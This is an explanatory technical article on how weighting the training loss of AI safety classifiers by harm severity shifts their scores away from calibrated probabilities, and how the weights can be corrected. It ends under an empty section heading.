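# Does weighting safety classifiers by harm severity destroy their calibration?

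## Severity weights, classifier scores and calibration

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that scores a prompt, a response or an AI agent's action for harm on a scale from 0 to 1. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these classifiers to catch requests for help with weapons, cyberattacks or abuse, and replies that provide it. A rule then turns the score into a step such as blocking the reply or sending the conversation for review. Some developers train their classifiers to penalize a missed severe harm more heavily than a false alarm, because they consider letting a working bomb recipe through worse than turning away a chemistry student. This training may change what the scores mean, so that a score of 0.3 may no longer correspond to a 30% chance of harm and would mislead anyone who relies on it as a probability.

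### From input to action

Guard models are language models that developers have fine-tuned to label prompts or responses safe or unsafe. Their output is a word, so the score has to come from one step earlier. Before a language model emits a word, it computes a raw number, a logit, for every entry in its vocabulary. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, take the logits z of the two verdict words, ignore all the others, and rescale the pair so that they add up to one:

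score = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

With a logit of 3 for "safe" and 1 for "unsafe", the score is 0.12. This score has the form of a probability, but that alone is no reason to trust it as one. Liu and colleagues excluded hosted moderation services from their tests because those services' scores "cannot be simply interpreted as probability".

A probe is a much smaller classifier that takes as input the monitored model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. The model has therefore already done most of the computation when the probe starts. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, run the prompt through a Google Gemini model, collect the activations at one middle layer, combine them into a single number, and scale it to between 0 and 1. If the result exceeds a threshold, the system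 can intervene. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, repeat the scoring at every token (a word or piece of a word), so an alert can come in the middle of a sentence.

The effect of a score depends on who or what receives it. In the simplest arrangement, an automatic filter compares the score with the threshold and blocks or passes the content. Kramár and colleagues also test a cascade with two thresholds. The system passes everything below the lower one, flags everything above the upper one, and sends the cases in between to a large language model. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a similar arrangement, in which a probe that needs little compute screens all traffic and a stronger classifier examines whatever looks suspicious. OpenAI's 2026 system card for its GPT-5.6 models describes classifiers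 on the model's activations that pause the reply while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. Accounts that reach certain risk thresholds may then go to deeper automated review and sometimes to a person.

### What calibration means

A classifier is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives score p, a fraction p are harmful. The idea comes from weather forecasting. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. Fifteen of them gave a chance of rain between 40 and 49%, and it rained after eight of those, or 53%, so the forecasts in that range were slightly too low. Calibration is a property of a long run of cases, so no single forecast could have revealed this.

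Calibration also depends on who decides what counts as harmful. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) had two people label the same 1,050 prompt-response pairs. One marked 161 pairs as harmful and the other 103. A classifier perfectly calibrated to the first person's labels would overestimate how often the second person labels a pair harmful.

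The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It compares confidence with accuracy. Confidence is the probability the classifier assigns to its own verdict, so a score of 0.1 amounts to a "safe" verdict with confidence 0.9. To compute ECE, one sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin weight in proportion to its size. Here is a made-up example with 1,000 verdicts:

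| Confidence range | Verdicts | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.90 to 1.00 | 600 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.036 |

The ECE is 0.071, or about 7 percentage points. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of content moderators, reports an average of 0.13 for dedicated guard models. ECE depends somewhat on the choice of bins, because wide bins hide detail and narrow ones hold too few cases to estimate a frequency.

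A low ECE doesn't rule out scores that consistently overstate harm, which matters for severity weights. Suppose 100 requests score 0.9 and 80 of them are harmful, while another 100 score 0.1 and none is harmful. The scores overstate harm by ten points in both groups. But all 200 verdicts have confidence 0.9, and 180 of them are right, so the ECE is zero. Silva Filho and colleagues call calibration of confidence and calibration of each class equivalent when there are only two classes, but here the first holds and the second doesn't. Binning by the harm score and comparing it with the frequency of harm would reveal the error.

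### Ranking is a different property

Ranking is a classifier's ability to give harmful requests higher scores than benign ones. It can be perfect even when every score is wrong as a probability. For example, if two of ten requests are harmful, a classifier might give both of them 0.4 and the eight benign requests 0.3. A threshold of 0.35 separates the two groups perfectly, but calibrated scores for the same two groups would be 1 and 0. A classifier that gives all ten requests 0.2 is calibrated, since two in ten are harmful, but it is useless for deciding which to block.

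Squared error, the squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for harmful, 0 for benign), increases with both faults. On the ten requests, it averages 0.144 for the perfect ranker and 0.16 for the constant classifier. Silva Filho and colleagues explain how to split such a loss into calibration loss, which comes from scores that don't match frequencies, and refinement loss, which comes from giving harmful and benign cases the same score. Although the two totals are similar, the ranker's is all calibration loss and the constant classifier's is all refinement loss. Only the ranker's loss can be eliminated without better information about the requests.

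Some uses of a score need only the ranking. Alfano and colleagues chose their alert threshold so that the probe would flag at most 5% of benign validation conversations, and it then caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in their test set. (They call this step calibrating the probe, which is a different sense of the word.) If some distortion had doubled or halved every score, they could have moved the threshold to match and flagged exactly the same passages. But a reviewer who sees "0.3" beside a conversation and must decide whether to spend an hour on it needs the number itself to be right, as does a developer who wants to combine the score with an estimate of how much damage a miss would do.

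### Why log loss rewards the true probability

Classifiers learn by adjusting their internal parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how bad each score was given the correct label. The standard choice is log loss, also called cross-entropy. Write p for the score and y for the label, with y = 1 for harmful and y = 0 for benign:

loss = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

If a classifier assigns probability p to a case being harmful, its log loss is −ln p when the case is harmful and −ln(1 − p) when it is benign. The loss is small when the classifier gives the correct label a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

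On any one case the best score is 0 or 1, whichever matches the label. It may seem odd, then, that log loss should reward anything in between. The explanation is that the classifier can't tell apart all the cases it meets, and has to give one score to many that look alike. Suppose 5% of a group of similar requests are harmful. The expected loss per request is −0.05 ln p − 0.95 ln(1 − p), and it comes out as follows:

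| Score p | Expected log loss |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.240 |
| 0.03 | 0.204 |
| 0.05 | 0.199 |
| 0.10 | 0.215 |
| 0.20 | 0.292 |
| 0.50 | 0.693 |

The lowest value is at the true probability. The same holds for any true probability q, because the slope of the expected loss, −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only when p = q. A loss whose expected value is lowest at the true probability and nowhere else is called strictly proper. Squared error is also strictly proper.

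Many reasonable-looking losses are not minimised by the true probability. If 5% of a group of requests are harmful and the classifier gives each a score of p, the expected absolute error (the distance between score and label) is 0.05 + 0.90p. This is lowest at p = 0, so a classifier that minimised it would output 0 for requests with a 5% chance of harm. *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations* (2025) nevertheless uses a training loss that it describes as penalising misclassification linearly in probability, and prefers it to a weighted log loss because missed cases are critical to its problem.

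A strictly proper loss has its lowest expected value when a classifier outputs the true probabilities, but a trained classifier may not reach that minimum. The training set is finite, the model may be too simple to represent the true probabilities, and the traffic it later classifies may differ from its training data. Kramár and colleagues train their probes on plain log loss, which is strictly proper, but that doesn't guarantee calibrated scores. Calibration error can be large even in a classifier that otherwise performs well. Liu and colleagues measured an ECE of 34.9% for a guard model that classified adversarial prompts well by ordinary standards.

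### Putting severity into the loss

A severity weight is a factor w that multiplies the loss on harmful examples:

weighted loss = −w y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

With w = 1, this is ordinary log loss. With w = 20, a harmful request that scores 0.1 adds 46.1 to the loss instead of 2.3. A benign request that scores 0.9 is an equally large error, but it still adds 2.3. The total loss is the same as if the training set contained twenty copies of every harmful example.

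The case for weighting errors by severity is that some do more harm than others. *aipsy-judge* (2026), a paper on a classifier that flags mental-health crises in chatbot conversations, compares the crisis flag to a smoke alarm. According to the paper, a false positive means a person has to take a second look, while a false negative "costs the thing the screen exists to protect". *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) applies the same reasoning to robots, using a weight that rises when the robot is moving fast or is close to obstacles.

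Missed harms needn't get the most weight, however. Kramár and colleagues gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary, harmless prompts. They applied this weighting when choosing the threshold, after training, and did not change the loss. A misuse filter screens prompts from an enormous number of legitimate users, so even a small false-alarm rate will interrupt many of them.

### Weighting for rarity

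Developers weight harmful examples not only for severity but also because the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful, is usually low. Of the 41,944 prompt-response pairs that Mishra and colleagues collected, 1,535 were harmful, a base rate of 3.66%. Over half of the prompts in the same collection were labeled malicious, so the base rate depends heavily on what is counted. Particular kinds of harm can be far rarer. Self-harm accounted for 0.06% of texts in the data behind the moderation classifier *LionGuard* (2024).

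A classifier that labelled all of Mishra and colleagues' pairs safe would be right 96% of the time. They report that plain fine-tuning worked poorly on such imbalanced data, and they compared several remedies, including a weighted loss and resampling the training set until 20% of it was harmful. Raising the harmful share from 3.7% to 20% has the same effect on the expected loss as giving harmful pairs a weight of about 6.5. Balancing the two classes completely would take a weight of about 26. Alfano and colleagues balance their classes by giving harmful and benign passages equal total weight in the loss.

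A weight of 20 gives the same formula and the same trained classifier whether it is chosen for rarity or for severity, but the two kinds of weight should change for different reasons. If harmful requests became twice as common, a weight chosen to offset a low base rate should fall by about half, while a severity weight should stay the same. If a new model made successful misuse twice as damaging, only the severity weight should change, and it should double. Inverse-frequency weighting would give the same weight to a rare insult and to equally rare instructions for making a nerve agent.

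Developers often weight a category both because it is rare and because missing it is harmful. *Detection of Suicidal Risk on Social Media* (2025) weights each category of post by the inverse of its frequency, and notes that the rarer category, posts about actual attempts, is also the more urgent one to find. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a classifier for filtering training data in which a factor λ multiplies the loss on unsafe text. The stated reason is that unsafe text is rare, but the researchers choose values of λ that catch more of it with some loss of overall accuracy, because removing unsafe text is their main aim. It is hard to tell how much of λ corrects for rarity and how much reflects a judgement about harm, so someone who later wanted to change one and keep the other would have no basis for choosing a new value.

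### A request with a 5% chance of harm

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to disable a burglar alarm without the code. Most people who ask this have moved into a house and found the alarm going off. Say that five of every hundred requests the classifier can't distinguish from this one are harmful. The developer judges that helping a burglar is twenty times as bad as refusing a homeowner, so it trains the classifier with a severity weight of 20.

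Without the weight, the expected loss on this request is the one in the table above, −0.05 ln p − 0.95 ln(1 − p), and it is lowest at a score of 0.05. The weight multiplies the harmful term by 20, and since 20 × 0.05 = 1, the expected loss becomes

−1.00 ln p − 0.95 ln(1 − p)

The request still has a 5% chance of being harmful, but a score of 0.05 no longer minimises the loss. What score will the classifier learn to give instead, and can someone who sees only that score recover the 5%?

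## What theory predicts for one fixed severity weight

In theory, the classifier will learn to give the burglar-alarm request a score of about 0.51, which anyone who knows the severity weight can convert back to 5%. With a weight of 20, the 5 harmful requests in every 100 count as 100, against 95 benign ones. Log loss is lowest when the score matches the frequency of harm, which after weighting is 100/195, or about 0.513.

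From here on, p stands for the true probability of harm and q for the score that minimises the weighted loss. For a weight of w on harmful examples and 1 on benign ones,

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

### Why the formula holds for every strictly proper loss

Nothing in the formula depends on log loss. Take any strictly proper loss, and write L(q, 1) for its value when the case is harmful and L(q, 0) for its value when the case is benign. The expected weighted loss is

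wp L(q, 1) + (1 − p) L(q, 0)

Now divide by wp + 1 − p. This number doesn't contain q, so the division rescales the loss without moving its lowest point. With r = wp / (wp + 1 − p), the result is

r L(q, 1) + (1 − r) L(q, 0)

This is the unweighted expected loss on a case that has probability r of being harmful. Because the loss is strictly proper, the expected loss is lowest at q = r. Goto (2026), in *Odds-Shift Slippage in One-vs-Rest Rankers*, gives essentially this proof, and Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, reach the same formula by calculus. A developer who switched from log loss to squared error and kept the weight of 20 would still get 0.513.

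The formula is simpler in terms of odds, p/(1 − p). A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. The weight multiplies the odds by w, which here gives 20 to 19. On the log-odds scale multiplication becomes addition, so every score moves up by the same amount:

ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) + ln w

Since ln 20 is about 3.00, the log-odds of the burglar-alarm request go from −2.94 to 0.05. Every other request also moves up by 3.00, but the effect on the score itself varies a great deal:

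| True probability p | Score, w = 5 | Score, w = 20 | Score, w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.091 |
| 0.01 | 0.048 | 0.168 | 0.503 |
| 0.05 | 0.208 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| 0.20 | 0.556 | 0.833 | 0.962 |
| 0.50 | 0.833 | 0.952 | 0.990 |
| 0.90 | 0.978 | 0.994 | 0.999 |

When harm is rare, the score is roughly w times the true probability. When harm is nearly certain, the score can be only slightly higher than the true probability, because it cannot exceed 1. In between, the score can be much higher than the true probability. With a weight of 20, the gap is widest for requests with an 18% chance of harm, which score 0.82.

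As the weight grows without limit, every score approaches 1, however small the chance of harm. Forecasters face the same incentive to overstate risk when the public judges them only on disasters that happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulated an ideal forecaster and an "extremist" who added 2.5 to each of the ideal forecasts. Over all outcomes, the extremist's average error was about four times the ideal forecaster's (2.51 against 0.64), but on the highest 5% of outcomes it was smaller (1.16 against 1.35).

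### Recovering the probability

Solving the formula for p gives its inverse:

p = q / (q + w(1 − q))

For the burglar-alarm request, the inverse gives 0.513 / (0.513 + 20 × 0.487) = 0.05. The weighted classifier is badly miscalibrated, since it gives a score of 0.51 to requests that are harmful one time in twenty. But requests with different chances of harm still get different scores, so the weighting loses no information. Caplin and colleagues call the output of the inverse a loss-corrected confidence score, and they found it was close to calibrated on chest X-rays.

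To use the inverse, one has to know the total weight applied in training, which may also include a correction for the rarity of positive examples. The documentation for *BCEWithLogitsLoss*, a loss function in the widely used machine-learning library PyTorch, gives the example of a dataset with 100 positives and 300 negatives, where the weight on positives would be 3. If a developer balanced Mishra and colleagues' data this way, with a weight of about 26, and then multiplied by 20 for severity, the total weight would be 520. The burglar-alarm request would score 0.965. Someone who knew only about the severity weight would invert with 20 and conclude that the request had a 58% chance of being harmful.

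The weight also has to be the same for every harmful case. If explosives had a weight of 100 and burglary a weight of 5, a single harm score would depend on the mix of the two as well as on the chance of harm, so no single number could convert the score back to that chance. A classifier with a separate score for each category avoids this problem if the weight is fixed within each category. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) shows that each category's score is then its probability times its weight, divided by the sum of these products over all the categories. Suppose a request has a 90% chance of being benign, an 8% chance of being about burglary and a 2% chance of being about explosives. With weights of 1, 5 and 100, the scores are 0.27, 0.12 and 0.61. Dividing each score by its weight and rescaling the results to add up to one recovers the original percentages.

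Finally, training has to have minimised the weighted loss. Caplin and colleagues state this as a condition on the scores alone. They call a classifier loss-calibrated if its loss can't be reduced by changing one score to another in every case that received it. They prove that this holds exactly when the corrected scores are calibrated. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate. One that interprets only half of its requests correctly can still be loss-calibrated, and its corrected scores then give the frequency of harm among requests that share a score.

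### The same decisions with a different threshold

A filter that blocks every request with a weighted score above 0.5 blocks whenever wp > 1 − p, which is the same as

p > 1/(1 + w)

With a weight of 20, the cut-off is a true probability of 1/21, or 4.8%, so the filter only just blocks the burglar-alarm request. An unweighted classifier with a threshold of 0.048 would block exactly the same requests. Other thresholds can be converted using the inverse. For example, sending a reviewer everything with a weighted score above 0.9 means sending everything with more than a 31% chance of harm.

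In the ideal case, the developer could make any change in decisions that comes from weighting the loss by moving the threshold instead. For example, if the developer decided that helping a burglar was fifty times as bad as refusing a homeowner, it could lower the threshold on the existing weighted scores from 0.5 to 0.29 and get the same decisions as it would by retraining with a weight of 50. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, recommended leaving the training data alone and applying costs only when making decisions, though the methods he analysed were decision trees and Bayesian classifiers, which model each class separately.

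All this takes p as given, which assumes that the classifier learns to tell requests apart equally well with and without the weight. Autor and colleagues argue that it may not, because the weight also changes how much learning to separate requests reduces the loss. With a weight of 99, a request with a 30% chance of harm should score 0.977 and one with a 60% chance 0.993. These scores are so close that confusing the two requests adds little to the loss. When the weights are scaled to average one, learning to separate an even mixture of these two kinds of request lowers the expected log loss by 0.002, compared with 0.046 without weighting.

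The effect reverses at very low probabilities, as Autor and colleagues acknowledge. On the same scaling, a weight of 99 increases the gain from fine distinctions among requests with less than a 1% chance of harm. Much of the traffic that reaches a safety classifier may be in that range, so it's unclear from this argument whether a severity weight would help or hinder learning there.

### Copies, deletions and base rates

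A developer can produce the same distortion without changing the loss by adding copies of the harmful examples, which is the effect a weight imitates. Keeping all the harmful examples and randomly deleting nineteen of every twenty benign ones also works, because only the ratio of harmful to benign examples matters. Elkan's first theorem gives the factor by which to multiply the number of benign examples, and he notes that weights, copies or deletions can all implement it. For a classifier that decides at 0.5, a target threshold of 1/21 gives a factor of one twentieth.

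The inverse carries over too. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, study classifiers whose developers kept each benign example with some probability π. Their correction is

p = qπ / (1 − q + qπ)

With π = 1/w, this is the inverse above. It depends on the condition in Elkan's proof that changing the number of benign examples must not change their mix. Suppose a developer deletes mostly easy cases, such as questions about recipes and the weather, and keeps the ones that resemble harmful requests. The scores of borderline requests will then shift less than those of easy ones, and a single weight can't correct both.

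Copying harmful examples raises the base rate of the training set, so one can also describe a weighted score as a correct probability for a different population. On Mishra and colleagues' data, a weight of 20 trains the classifier as if the harmful share were 43% instead of 3.66%. Within speaker recognition, where a system judges whether a recording contains a particular person's voice, this way of thinking is standard. Brümmer and Doddington (2013), in *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules*, treat the weights in the loss as a "synthetic class prior", a base rate that the developer chooses. They split the log-odds into two parts:

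log-odds of a case = log-odds of the base rate + evidence from the case itself

The evidence term is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a case like this appears among harmful examples than among benign ones. If the burglar-alarm request came from traffic with a base rate of 3.66%, its log-odds of −2.94 would be the sum of a base-rate term of −3.27 and an evidence term of +0.33. A weight of 20 changes the base-rate term to −0.27 and does not change the evidence term. The sum is then about 0.05, which again gives a score of 0.51.

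If a criminal campaign multiplied the real odds of harm by twenty, the weighted scores would be calibrated without correction, and the unweighted ones would be too low. This holds only if the campaign sends more of the same kinds of harmful request. If the burglars also changed their wording, the evidence term would change and the formula would no longer apply. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) gives the example of an outbreak, in which more people have a disease but its symptoms stay the same. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) describes the reverse problem, in which developers deliberately train many medical scoring systems on data with a more even balance of sick and healthy patients than a clinic would see.

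### When training doesn't produce the predicted shift

Deep neural networks can end up with a much smaller shift than ln w. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reports that weights affected networks' decisions early in training, but after many passes through the data had no clear relationship to how often the networks chose each class. This is probably because a large network can fit every training example almost perfectly, which brings the loss on each example so close to zero that it stays small even when multiplied by a weight of 20.

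Deleting examples did have a noticeable effect in the same experiments, so weighting and resampling are not always equivalent in practice. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) also found that the effect of weights faded as training continued, unless training included L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters that makes a perfect fit harder to reach.

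The weight's effect depends on how long training lasts. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* notes that developers usually fine-tune BERT, an early language model, for three or four passes, while networks with the more extreme weights took over a hundred passes to settle. A briefly fine-tuned guard model might therefore keep much of its shift. But if the weight's effect has faded, applying the inverse would turn a correct score of 0.30 into 0.02.

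Goto measured the shortfall in boosted-tree models, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. The task was to predict which of 24 products a bank's customers would take up next. Goto trained one set of models without weights and an otherwise identical set that weighted each product according to its rarity, with weights from 78 to more than 8 million. Unequal weights change the order in which a customer's products rank, so the formula predicts some harm to the recommendations. However, adding ln w to the unweighted models' log-odds reproduced only 23% of the weighted models' loss in ranking quality. The same adjustment reproduced 98% of the loss for a neural network trained on the same data.

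The trees behave this way for two reasons. First, some settings limit how far each tree can move a score. With 60 trees, a learning rate of 0.05 and a limit of 1 per tree, the overall shift can't exceed 60 × 0.05 × 1 = 3.0. That is barely enough for a weight of 20, and a weight of 1,000 would need 6.9. Second, without any limit, about one in six of the stored scores was exactly 1.0. The inverse turns a score of 1 into a probability of 1 whatever the weight, so it can't separate those cases. Some of these scores are 1.0 only because the computer rounds probabilities very close to 1 up to 1, and a system that saved the log-odds instead could still distinguish many of the cases.

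### Why temperature scaling can't undo the shift

A developer who doesn't trust the theoretical shift can estimate a correction from labelled cases that the classifier didn't see in training. The most popular method is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a single positive number T, the temperature. With two classes, this is the same as dividing the log-odds by T. A temperature above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. The developer picks the T that gives the lowest log loss on the labelled cases.

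Temperature scaling suits a classifier that is too confident in both directions. It can't correct a severity weight, because dividing zero by T gives zero. A score of 0.5 stays at 0.5, and a score on one side of it never crosses to the other. The burglar-alarm request has a weighted score of 0.513 and needs to come down to 0.05, but no temperature can bring it below 0.5:

| True probability | Weighted score (w = 20) | After T = 0.5 | After T = 2 | After subtracting ln 20 from the log-odds |
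|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.168 | 0.039 | 0.310 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.513 | 0.526 | 0.506 | 0.05 |
| 0.20 | 0.833 | 0.962 | 0.691 | 0.20 |

Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of the logits that never changes which class ranks highest. It therefore can't reduce accuracy, which people usually regard as an advantage. After weighted training, however, this same property prevents it from correctly recalibrating the scores, because many requests that score above 0.5 are probably benign and need to move below 0.5.

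Platt scaling adds the missing term. It fits two numbers, a scale a and an intercept b:

corrected log-odds = a × (log-odds of the score) + b

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes temperature scaling as the special case in which b is zero. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which popularised temperature scaling, presents it as the simplest extension of Platt's method. For a classifier that has fully responded to a weight of 20, the correct values are a = 1 and b = −3.00. If the classifier is also overconfident, setting a below 1 can correct that too.

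The fitted scale can therefore help diagnose what went wrong. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports calibration errors between 0.234 and 0.291 for models with class weights, while their calibration slopes, which correspond to a, were between 0.91 and 1.20. A nearly constant shift would produce this combination of large errors and slopes close to 1. When the researchers retrained two of the models without weights, the errors fell to 0.0031 and 0.0019.

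Platt's method works here only if its input is the log-odds. Many people feed it the score itself, and Phelps and colleagues prove that this can't correct a classifier that has perfectly learned its resampled training data. The failure can be hard to notice. Suppose someone fits the raw-score version to the classifier with a weight of 20, and it is exactly right for requests with a 1% and a 20% chance of harm. It will also be nearly right at 5%, but it will give 0.35 for a request with a 90% chance of harm, and its output can never exceed 0.36. The raw-score version does work for classifiers whose own errors squeeze scores towards the middle in a particular way. For cases in between, Phelps and colleagues recommend replacing the straight line in the log-odds with a flexible curve.

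The need for an intercept also arises with more than two classes. On a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, Alexandari and colleagues found that after temperature scaling, the average predicted probability of each category still differed systematically from its true share. Adding an intercept for each category greatly reduced the difference. *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions* (2026) fits both a shift and a scale for each category relative to a baseline category.

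The exact inverse needs no labelled data, but it relies on the recorded weight and assumes that training produced the full shift. Platt scaling needs neither the weight nor that assumption because it estimates the actual shift, but it does need a labelled sample with the same base rate as real traffic. Because harmful requests are rare, a developer may build a sample that is half harmful. If the real base rate is 1%, the fitted intercept will then be too high by ln 99, or about 4.6, which is a larger error than the severity weight of 20 caused.

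## What theory predicts when severity varies from case to case

Few developers would give an insult the same severity weight as a recipe for a nerve agent. When the weight varies, no single inverse can turn every score back into a probability. Whether the probability can still be recovered depends on what sets the weight, which may be the request itself, a severity rating that exists only in the training data, or the classifier's own output. It also depends on whether the weight applies to benign examples as well as harmful ones.

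### A weight on both labels

Suppose a developer gives every question about explosives a weight of 100 and every question about locks a weight of 5, whether the question is harmful or benign. Write w(x) for the weight of request x. The expected loss is

w(x) × [−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]

For any one request, w(x) is a constant that multiplies the ordinary expected loss. It increases the loss for both overestimates and underestimates on requests about explosives, but the expected loss is still lowest at q = p, so the scores are still probabilities and need no correction.

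This holds only if the classifier is flexible enough to score each request separately, and a small probe may not be. Suppose it has to give the same score to two equally common kinds of request: explosives questions, with a 2% chance of harm and a weight of 100, and lock questions, with a 20% chance of harm and a weight of 5. The score that minimises the weighted loss is (100 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.20)/105, or 0.029, although 11% of these requests are harmful. That score would be calibrated if people asked about explosives twenty times as often as they asked about locks.

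*Severity-Aware Weighted Loss for Arabic Medical Text Generation* (Alansary, Mohamed and Hamdi, 2026) fine-tunes language models to answer patients' complaints. A separate classifier reads each complaint and estimates the probabilities that the case is non-critical, neutral or critical. The version that worked best multiplies the loss on every token of the doctor's answer by 0.5 × P(non-critical) + P(neutral) + 1.5 × P(critical). Because this weight doesn't depend on which token comes next, the true token probabilities still minimise the loss. A weight computed from the answer would instead make words typical of grave answers more probable than they are in doctors' real replies.

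The weighted models did better than ordinarily fine-tuned ones (66.1% against 59.7% for one small model), but it's unclear how much of the improvement came from severity. The severity classifier was right only about 52% of the time, and in the paper's three example complaints it gave each category a probability close to one third. The weights for those complaints all fall between 0.95 and 1.03. If the examples are typical, the weighted loss was almost the same as the unweighted one.

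### A weight on harmful examples that the input determines

Severity weights usually multiply only the loss on harmful examples. If the weight can be computed from the input, the fixed-weight formula holds with w(x) in place of w, and so does its inverse:

p = q / (q + w(x)(1 − q))

Caplin and colleagues derive the best score for one case at a time, so their derivation doesn't require every case to have the same weight.

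In fraud detection, the standard example, missing a fraudulent transaction costs the amount of the transaction, while a false alarm costs a fixed sum for the investigation (Kang and Mussmann, 2026, *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*). If an investigation costs $10, a $200 transfer has a weight of 20 and a $10,000 transfer has a weight of 1,000. If each has a 1% chance of being fraudulent, they score 0.17 and 0.91. The bank knows both amounts, so it can convert either score back to 1%.

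Unlike a fixed weight, a varying weight changes the ranking. A $200 transfer with a 30% chance of fraud scores 0.90, just below the $10,000 transfer with a 1% chance. Sorting by raw score therefore doesn't put the most likely frauds first.

The inverse also needs the weight of each new case, so the developer has to keep whatever computed the weights in training. A bank that weights by transfer amount will always have that amount. But if a topic classifier supplied the weights for a guard model and has been updated since, the inverse would use the wrong weights. The weights don't have to be good estimates of severity. Even a severity model that is wrong half the time shifts the scores by known amounts, which the inverse removes exactly.

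A developer could instead leave the loss unchanged and vary the threshold. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that when costs differ between records, each record can have its own threshold. For the two transfers, the thresholds would be true probabilities of 4.8% and 0.1%. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a guard model trained with ordinary cross-entropy, uses a coarser version of this, with a separate threshold for each label that the developers set on held-out data after training.

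Some losses discard the probability even when every cost is known. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020) trains a model directly on expected cost. For a transfer of amount A, an investigation cost c and a score q, that cost is

qc + (1 − q)pA

This is a straight line in q, so its lowest point is at one end: 1 if pA is greater than c, and 0 if it is smaller. For the $200 transfer, any chance of fraud above 5% pushes the score towards 1, and a 6% chance becomes indistinguishable from a 90% chance. (The cut-off is 5% and not 4.8% because this loss also counts the $10 for investigations that do find fraud.)

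### Severity that only the training labels record

People often rate severity after reading a whole conversation, or after learning what happened afterward, while the classifier has only the request. In the example of the 100 burglar-alarm requests, suppose four of the five harmful ones came from teenagers planning a prank, each with a severity of 5, and one came from a violent burglar, with a severity of 80. The classifier can't tell the five apart. Their total weight in the loss is 4 × 5 + 80 = 100, the same as if each had a weight of 20, so the score is again 100/195, or 0.51.

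In general, the weight in the formula becomes s(x), the average severity of the harmful cases that look like x:

q = s(x)p / (s(x)p + 1 − p)

The inverse still exists, but nobody has recorded s(x), so it has to be estimated, for example by training a second model on only the harmful examples to predict severity from the request. When harm is rare, the recovered probability is almost inversely proportional to this estimate, so an estimate of 10 instead of 20 would turn the 5% into 9.5%.

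*Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown* describes two difficulties with the general problem. Costs and probabilities aren't independent, and the examples with known costs aren't representative of all examples. Both probably apply to safety data. Blatant requests are easier to find and rate than ambiguous ones, so a severity model would be trained mostly on blatant ones. Its estimates would then be least reliable for cases like the alarm question, where a score is hardest to interpret.

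If nothing in the request predicts severity, s(x) is the same for every request. The scheme is then equivalent to a fixed weight equal to the average severity, and the same inverse works for all cases. But a lower threshold would then achieve everything the weighting does.

Kang and Mussmann's experiments roughly fit this account. They gave more weight to examples that annotators agreed on or that lay far from a cut-off, because they considered errors on clear cases worse than errors on borderline ones. They then measured the total severity of the errors as a share of the maximum possible. On artificial data, where the input almost fully determined how severe an error would be, weighting reduced this share from 0.50% to 0.40%. On online comments labelled for toxicity, it made no real difference (1.76% without weights and 1.79% with them). Weighting improved results on photographs of injured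 turkeys, but on photographs of plants it made them worse unless the whole network was fine-tuned. They suggest that such weights are useful to the extent that the input predicts severity, but they didn't measure predictability directly.

Their weights also apply to benign examples, which adds a distortion. A comment on which annotators vote 10–0 gets a weight of 2.40, and one on which they vote 6–4 gets 0.34. Suppose half of a group of similar comments are toxic by 6–4 votes and the other half are benign by 10–0 votes. The score that minimises the weighted loss is 0.34/(0.34 + 2.40), or 0.12, although half of the comments are toxic. A given vote split gets the same weight for either label, but the weight isn't a function of the input alone, so weighting changes the probability here, unlike in the example of the explosives and locks.

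### Two kinds of request with the same score

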